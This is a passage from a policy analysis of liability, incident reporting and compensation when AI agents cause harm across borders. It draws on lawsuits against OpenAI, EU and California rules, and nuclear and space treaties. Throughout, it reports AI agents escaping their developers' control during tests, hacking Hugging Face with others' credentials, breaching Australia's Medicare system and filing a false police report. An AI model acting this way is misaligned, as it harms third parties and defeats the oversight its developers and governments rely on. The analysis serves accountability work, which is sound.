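
The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws, neither of which requires proof that anyone intended to hack:

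- The unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. California says that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control when it did not.
- The public nuisance law lets the state act against conditions that endanger the public. California says that OpenAI's tests put at risk anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

The complaint discloses that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) gives the stonewalling accusation as much prominence as the hacks.

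These are allegations, and at least one deserves caution. The complaint refers to attacks on foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". This may mean the Medicare portal, but OpenAI and the Australian government both say the agent reached no patient's records.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up the profits from those practices. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted only 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000, less than half of what OpenAI was spending each day in October to search its records. If it counted every customer who relied on a misleading promise, the total could be very large. An order to change practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

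OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the company's technical reports, its stronger safeguards and its willingness to work with the attorney general. The first point is a weak legal defence, because competitors' carelessness does not excuse a company's own. The stronger safeguards could matter more, because a judge may see less need for an order if the danger has passed. By early December no court had publicly ruled on the claims.

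The outcome of the nuisance claim is hard to predict. Lead paint makers settled a nuisance case in California for $305 million in 2019, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one over opioids in 2021 because it thought the theory would have no limits.

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed their own case under the unfair competition law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists further incidents, including a false report to Philadelphia's police. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs such as these nonprofits must show that they themselves lost money or property to sue under this law.

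Neither suit would compensate C if its grid had been among the targets. But documents that emerge in California's case might give C the evidence for its own claim.

### The draft SAFE AI Act

Congress could settle much of this question with one statute. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A rogue agent's attack fits that description almost exactly, and the bill would remove the main difficulty with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

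As of December 4 the act was only a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. A final text would have to specify whether a careful company has any defence, whether lost trade counts as harm, and whether "third parties" include people abroad. If they don't, the act would be of no use to C.

Lawmakers could also shield AI companies from liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for a "liability exemption", which he opposed, Tucker reports. An exemption could block lawsuits by foreign victims, as happened when Mexico sued American gun manufacturers over violence by drug cartels. In 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ended that case because a 2005 law protects gun manufacturers from most such suits.

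### Suing from another country

C's government can sue the company in A. American courts generally accept suits by foreign governments that the US government recognises, and the CFAA's definition of a "person" includes governmental entities. C can claim for its own losses, such as damaged equipment. American courts have been much less willing to let a foreign government claim on behalf of its whole population, so C's citizens might have to sue for themselves.

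The company may then argue that the case belongs in C's courts. Union Carbide made this argument after gas leaked from its Indian subsidiary's plant in Bhopal in 1984 and killed thousands of people. India passed a law that made the government the victims' sole representative, then sued the American parent company in New York. The judge sent the case to India in 1986, and three years later India settled for $470 million after claiming more than $3 billion. C can reply that the logs and the engineers who ran the agent are in A, whereas most of the Bhopal witnesses and records were in India.

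If C sues at home instead and wins, it would have to ask an American state court to recognise the judgment before collecting in the United States. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 makes it easier to enforce civil judgments abroad, but as of 2025 the United States had signed but not ratified it. California's courts regularly recognise foreign awards of compensation but not foreign fines, so an Australian fine on OpenAI would be hard to collect there.

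American judges check whether the foreign court had a proper basis for jurisdiction, which usually means that the defendant chose to do something in that country. If a rogue agent attacked C's grid, the company can say that the agent chose the target and that the company never chose to do anything in C. That argument is weaker if the company already sells its products in C, as OpenAI does in Australia.

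Evidence is less of a problem. An American statute lets federal judges order a company to produce documents for use in a foreign court, even where no serious crime is involved. A judge can refuse or narrow the request, and the company would claim that its logs contain trade secrets.

A government operator would be harder to sue than a company. One lawsuit accused Ethiopia's government of infecting a computer in Maryland with spyware, but an American appeals court threw it out in 2017 because part of the alleged wrongdoing took place abroad. If agents run by Britain's AISI had damaged an American's computer, the owner might have faced the same objection.

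### Open-weight models that strangers have modified

Suppose the company in A published its model's weights, an unknown person removed the safeguards, and another unknown person launched the agent that caused the blackout in C. The person who launched the agent would be the natural defendant, but nobody can find them.

C would then try to hold the original developer responsible. It could argue that the developer should have expected people to remove the safeguards, since they do so with most popular open-weight models. The developer would reply that it neither made the dangerous version nor ran it. Patel supported the developer's position when he told Congress that the government cannot punish people who "created something lawfully" that a criminal then changed. Just Security notes a similar difficulty with treating developers as accomplices, which usually requires proof that they intended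 to further a crime. Such intent is hard to prove when a general-purpose model has many lawful uses.

The EU directive mostly shifts responsibility to whoever substantially modified the product. It also exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a developer that publishes a model's weights to attract paying customers might not qualify.

A negligence claim against the developer is probably C's best hope, and it depends on what the developer tested before release. A developer can't recall weights once they are public, so a careful one would check beforehand how dangerous the model becomes without its safeguards. Even if the claim succeeds, the developer may be a small laboratory that cannot pay for the damage from a national blackout. If the claim fails, C's victims would need insurance or a compensation fund.

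### Could the agent itself be responsible?

Agents in the Hugging Face attack broke in on purpose, in some sense. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* describes a commentary in the legal publication Above the Law that treats the models as having the intent that hacking law requires. The post objects that this basically grants the agent personhood. According to HSF Kramer, an agent is not currently a legal person, so any civil liability falls on the people or organisations around it.

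Companies are legal persons, so legal personhood does not require consciousness. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for damage they caused. Many AI researchers and lawyers protested, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personhood.

The main objection to making an agent a legal person is that it owns nothing, so C would collect nothing if it won a judgment against the agent. The company could also argue that C had already sued the responsible party. Lawmakers could require each agent to carry insurance or hold a fund, but they could just as easily require that of the company without creating a new kind of legal person.

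Maritime law shows when suing a thing makes sense. Someone with a claim over a collision can have a court seize the ship itself, even if the owner is hidden behind companies in several countries, because the ship is valuable and the court can sell it. An agent's weights may also be valuable, but a court that seized one copy could not be sure there were no others.

A more useful idea is to give agents legal duties without rights or property. Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars proposed a version of this in 2025, so that developers would have to design agents to obey the law. If a statute made agents capable of violating the CFAA, a court could find that an agent had violated it and then ask what the company did to prevent the violation. The company would face the penalty, based on the agent's intent. This would fill the gap that Ohm complained about, and it would shield the company only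 if lawmakers chose to hold the agent guilty instead of the company.

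## What rules exist or have been proposed on notification and compensation?

State C may not learn for months that an AI agent caused its blackout, or whose agent it was. A lawsuit against the company could then take years. Notification rules would give C the facts sooner, and compensation rules could get it paid without a dispute over who was careless. Some reporting rules already bind AI developers. No treaty yet provides compensation for harm by AI agents, but governments have written compensation treaties for harm caused by satellites and nuclear reactors.

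### Reporting duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One covers "high-risk" systems on the EU market, such as AI that helps run a power grid or sorts job applications. Under *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it happened within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The article's stated starting date is August 2, 2026, though the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems.

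The other duty fits rogue agents better. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, and where appropriate to national authorities. A voluntary Code of Practice turns this into deadlines, which the law firm network act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out:

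- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights.

The first report must describe the harm, the victims and the chain of events, as far as the developer knows them. Developers that sign the code must also follow media reports of incidents and give outsiders a clear way to report incidents, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). C's engineers could then use that channel to send their evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

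The two-day deadline may not apply to C's blackout, because a company could argue that the disruption was not irreversible once the grid was running again. The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches is more likely to apply. Models that a company uses only internally may fall outside these reporting duties, as they may fall outside the Commission's power to demand information.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, note that the law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident.

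The threshold for reporting an incident under SB 53 is high, however. LawAI's *How Should AI Companies Approach Internal Use Reporting Under SB 53?*, a guide for engineers at these companies, says that a reportable incident must have caused death or injury, realised a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in property damage), or at least materially increased such a risk. It concludes that the attack on Hugging Face probably did not qualify. A report need only include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to hand over any logs.

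If the company in A is Californian and a patient in C dies in the blackout, the company would probably have to report it to California officials. The statute lets those officials pass the report on to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Must anyone tell a victim state abroad? |
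|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | Authorities where the incident happened | Only if it is an EU member |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The AI Office, sometimes national authorities | No |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | State emergency office, or another suitable authority | No |
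| Australia's plan | Undecided, perhaps 72 hours | The Australian government | Only if the victim is Australia |

None of the laws in force requires a developer to notify the victim directly, whether the victim is a ministry or a small firm. Ordinary data breach laws mostly put the duty to report on the organisation that suffered the intrusion, so they don't fill this gap. In the Medicare case, that organisation was Services Australia, which did not know about the intrusion.

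### Australia's plan for 2027

Australia plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require AI companies to report breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome such a duty and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, according to *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. OpenAI had already promised in its apology to help Australia develop practical ways for developers to disclose such incidents.

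The government has not published a deadline. In September, Reuters reported that the duty might mirror Australian laws that give firms 72 hours to disclose an intrusion (*Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12, so under a 72-hour rule Australia would have heard by August 15 instead of on September 10. It could then have raised the matter with the American security minister at the Five Eyes meeting ten days later.

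The plan also includes penalties for companies that do not notify the government "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence for a company that develops a harmful model and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This resembles Slabe's proposal, but it refers only to developing the model, so it would cover a developer that leaves deployment to somebody else, which Slabe's wording does not.

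The threat of prosecution could discourage companies from reporting, but the government's review also recommended that officials explore protections for those who report incidents and near misses, as Bot Mutiny recounts. The model would be Australia's "limited use" rule, which restricts how officials can use what a company tells the government's cyber agencies about an attack. The European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The protection needs limits so that a company cannot escape all consequences for carelessness by confessing to it. A sensible rule would protect the report itself but let regulators prove the same facts from other evidence.

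Even a good Australian law would mainly protect Australia. If thirty countries passed similar laws, a company whose agent had attacked targets worldwide would have to fill in thirty forms with different deadlines. The European Commission has said its approach seeks to align with the common reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Alignment would make the forms easier to complete, but victims in countries without a law would still depend on the company's goodwill.

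### What governments agreed after Chernobyl

Nuclear law handles the problem differently, by requiring governments to notify one another. When a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government did not tell neighbouring countries. Two days later, a worker's contaminated shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only that evening. By then, people in several countries had lost time in which they could have kept cattle indoors or stopped children from drinking fresh milk.

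Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident. It applies when an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The state where the accident happens must immediately tell the states that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), what happened, when and where. It must also promptly share the information it has on the cause, the likely course of events and its protective measures, and maintain a contact point for questions. The duty also covers reactors owned by private companies, and it applies whether or not anyone was at fault.

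A similar treaty for AI would help C. As soon as A learned that one of its companies' agents was loose, it would have to tell C when the agent started, what its task had been, which addresses it was using and how it usually broke in. A would also need a domestic law requiring companies to report this information. The Soviet state ran the Chernobyl plant, but the US government does not run OpenAI's tests, so it could pass on only what the company told it.

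The convention has also failed in practice. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex, but Russia denied that there had been an accident and notified nobody. The treaty imposes no penalty on a government that stays silent. European detectors exposed the release anyway, but an intrusion by an AI agent leaves no such physical trace, and its victims may never notice it.

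The duty to notify also leaves out accidents with nuclear weapons, though governments may report them voluntarily. Military powers would surely ask for the same exception for military AI agents.

In September 2024, a group of scientists including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China met in Venice and proposed emergency preparedness agreements. Under these, national AI safety authorities would commit to incident reporting, model registration and contingency plans. Rival governments may refuse to reveal their companies' failures to each other. But the Soviet Union, the United States and China all signed the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents on the day it opened, during the Cold War, when radiation from Chernobyl had just shown them why they might need it.

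### The space treaty and Cosmos 954

The rule most generous to victims comes from space law. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a "launching state" must pay for damage that its space object causes on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or facilities for it. It is liable for private launches as well as its own. The victim's government claims through diplomatic channels and need not go to court first. If talks do not settle the claim within a year, either side can ask for a claims commission, but the commission's award is binding only if the parties have agreed to that.

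States have made one formal claim under the convention. On January 24, 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a small nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge, thinly populated area. Canada and the United States searched for the debris for months. Canada spent almost C$14 million and claimed C$6,041,174.70 of it from the Soviet Union, which agreed in April 1981 to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

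Canada recovered half its claim, and less than a quarter of its costs, after three years. But it got the money from a Cold War adversary, and it did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had made a mistake. One dispute in the case would also arise in C's. The convention covers death, injury and damage to property, and the debris had caused almost none of these. Canada argued that contaminated land was damaged property and that it could therefore recover the cost of the search. The settlement left that question open.

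Under an equivalent treaty for AI, A would owe C compensation for patients' deaths and damaged equipment, and C would not have to show that A had regulated badly. Whether A also owed the cost of emergency crews would be open to dispute, as it was for Canada. A factory that lost three days' production but had no damaged machinery might get nothing. Copying the definition of a launching state word for word would be a mistake, because C might then claim the whole sum from B, whose territory the agent used without B's permission.

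### Nuclear liability and the 2006 principles

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, both since revised, place all liability for a nuclear accident on the plant's operator, whether or not it was careless. Under this rule, known as channelling, victims do not have to work out whether the operator, the reactor's designer or a supplier of faulty valves was to blame. In return, national law may cap what the operator owes. The operator must carry insurance, and normally only one country's courts hear the claims.

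Channelling liability to the operator would suit AI tests, where several companies may be involved. Anthropic's and Meta's incidents both involved the contractor Irregular, and without channelling a victim would have to find out which company had left the internet connection open. Channelling would work less well if, for example, a small accounting firm ran an agent built on a large developer's model, because C could then claim only against the accounting firm. An AI convention would probably have to make the developer solely or jointly liable in such cases.

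The 1997 version of the Vienna Convention lets a state cap the operator's liability at about $400 million. If the blackout cost C $10 billion, that would cover only 4% of the loss. A liability scheme doesn't need a cap. Japan has none, and the company that ran the Fukushima plant has paid out more than ten trillion yen since the 2011 accident, with a great deal of help from the Japanese government.

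After the Chernobyl accident, foreign victims got no compensation through either the nuclear liability conventions or claims between governments. The Soviet Union had joined neither convention, and no government brought a formal claim against it.

In 2006 the International Law Commission, which had dealt with prevention in 2001, issued principles on allocating loss from hazardous activities. Under these principles, states should ensure "prompt and adequate compensation" for victims abroad, make the operator liable without proof of fault, and require it to have insurance or other financial security. If that money runs out, an industry fund or the state should help. Foreign victims should have the same access to courts as local ones.

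This combination would be better for C than the nuclear conventions, because it has a second source of money. But the principles are only recommendations, and like the 2001 articles on prevention, they cover only physical consequences, which makes them hard to apply to C's blackout. The Commission also defines the operator as whoever is in command or control when the incident occurs. The better reading is that this includes a company whose agent had escaped, because the company still controlled the activity in question, which was testing or running the agent. The company might argue, however, that nobody was in command or control by then.

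| Model | Who would pay | Would C have to prove carelessness? | What C would probably not recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space convention | State A | No | Trade lost by undamaged businesses |
| Nuclear conventions | The company and its insurer | No | Anything above the cap |
| 2006 principles | The company, then perhaps a fund or state A | No, if A has followed the principles | Anything at all, if A has ignored them |

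### Where the comparisons break down

When space debris or radiation from a reactor reaches another country, investigators can usually narrow the source to a few possibilities. Rocket launches are hard to hide because governments license private ones, other countries' satellites detect them, and a 1975 treaty requires states to register what they put into orbit. A reactor stays in one place for decades, and its licence names the operator.

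An agent may not appear on any such list. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it on a rented server without a licence or anyone seeing. If that agent caused a blackout in C, the "launching state" could be the country of the developer, of the person who removed the safeguards or of the person who started it. C may not know who either of those people is. Even if C didn't have to prove fault, it would still have to prove whose agent it was.

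Victims of a cyberattack can also do more to protect themselves than people in the path of a falling satellite. A grid operator, for example, can repair a known flaw. The space convention reduces a state's liability where the victim was grossly negligent. An AI treaty would need to apply such a clause far more often, or careful users would end up paying for the neglect of others.

The comparison is a better fit for the incidents that have happened so far. Nearly all known rogue agents belonged to a few large companies, which kept records and ran the agents on machines they owned or rented. A treaty limited to such companies would have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents. It would not cover an attack by an anonymous operator's modified open-weight model, and only a compensation fund seems realistic for the victims of such an attack.

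### Proposals for AI agents

In 2018 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states be liable for "international cybertorts", meaning cyber operations that cause significant harm abroad, even if the state broke no rule. At present a victim state can either absorb the loss or retaliate, and a claim for money would give it a less dangerous option. The proposal covered states' own operations, so C would need a treaty that extends it to companies' agents.

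The United States would have owed compensation in nearly every known case, so it has little reason to sign such a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union did accept liability for satellites when they were responsible for almost all launches. But launches were rare then, and the governments mostly controlled them, whereas OpenAI alone has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times. A government could make the treaty affordable by passing the cost on to companies, as the United States does by requiring private launch companies to carry insurance. Even so, Washington seems unlikely to agree to one soon.

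An insurance pool might come sooner, because a single country can set one up. Cristian Trout argued in 2024 that developers of the most advanced models should bear strict but limited liability for catastrophes, as reactor operators do, and that the law should require them to insure against it. Trout proposed that the government insure losses too large for private insurers and charge each developer according to experts' estimates of its risk. American reactor owners already have a pool. If the damage from an accident exceeds one owner's insurance, all of them contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion.

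When the American scheme began in 1957, insurers had little history of reactor accidents to go on. They may still object that AI agents have too little history for them to price the risk, and in 2025 several asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from their policies. A pool also gives competitors a reason to watch each other, and since 1979 American reactor operators have inspected one another's plants through a joint institute. Claims from many countries at once are a harder problem. A reactor accident usually happens at one plant, but copies of an agent could use the same flaw in twenty countries in a week, and a pool that could pay C in full might run out before the twentieth country claimed.

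Payouts from victims' own insurance may also depend on who was behind the attack. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude catastrophic state-backed attacks. A factory in C might therefore be paid if the agent was rogue but not if a government had sent it.

To get compensation from a particular company, victims need to know whose agent attacked them. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, linked to information such as who is responsible for it and its record of incidents. A website could check the identifier before letting an agent do anything important. A cryptographic signature would make the identifier hard to forge. Part of this already exists, since OpenAI's consumer agent began signing its web requests in 2025.

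A rogue agent can leave the signature off, or use somebody else's credentials, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Identifiers would still help with agents that start on legitimate work, such as the Medicare agent, which began by requesting statistics from a public website. If its requests had been signed and someone had read the server's logs, Services Australia could have traced them to OpenAI in June. Websites could also treat unsigned automated traffic with more suspicion, but they would then turn away harmless tools and make it harder to use the internet anonymously.

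The easiest idea to adopt is a political norm under which each government promises to stop agents run by its companies once it learns they are causing harm abroad. Members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, come close to this in Just Security, relying on states' existing duty of due diligence. They want the UN to appoint a special rapporteur to clarify how such rules apply to AI agents, and they call for effective remedies for victims. They concede that international accountability for agents' harm "is not a given".

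This promise would require much less than liability does, though governments often ignore voluntary norms, and the United States and Britain deny that due diligence binds them in cyberspace. The United States already accepts something similar for harmful activity on its territory that it has been told about, and its June order to Anthropic showed that it can get a model switched off. It would have to promise to use that power for an ally's benefit, and to name an official whom C can call.
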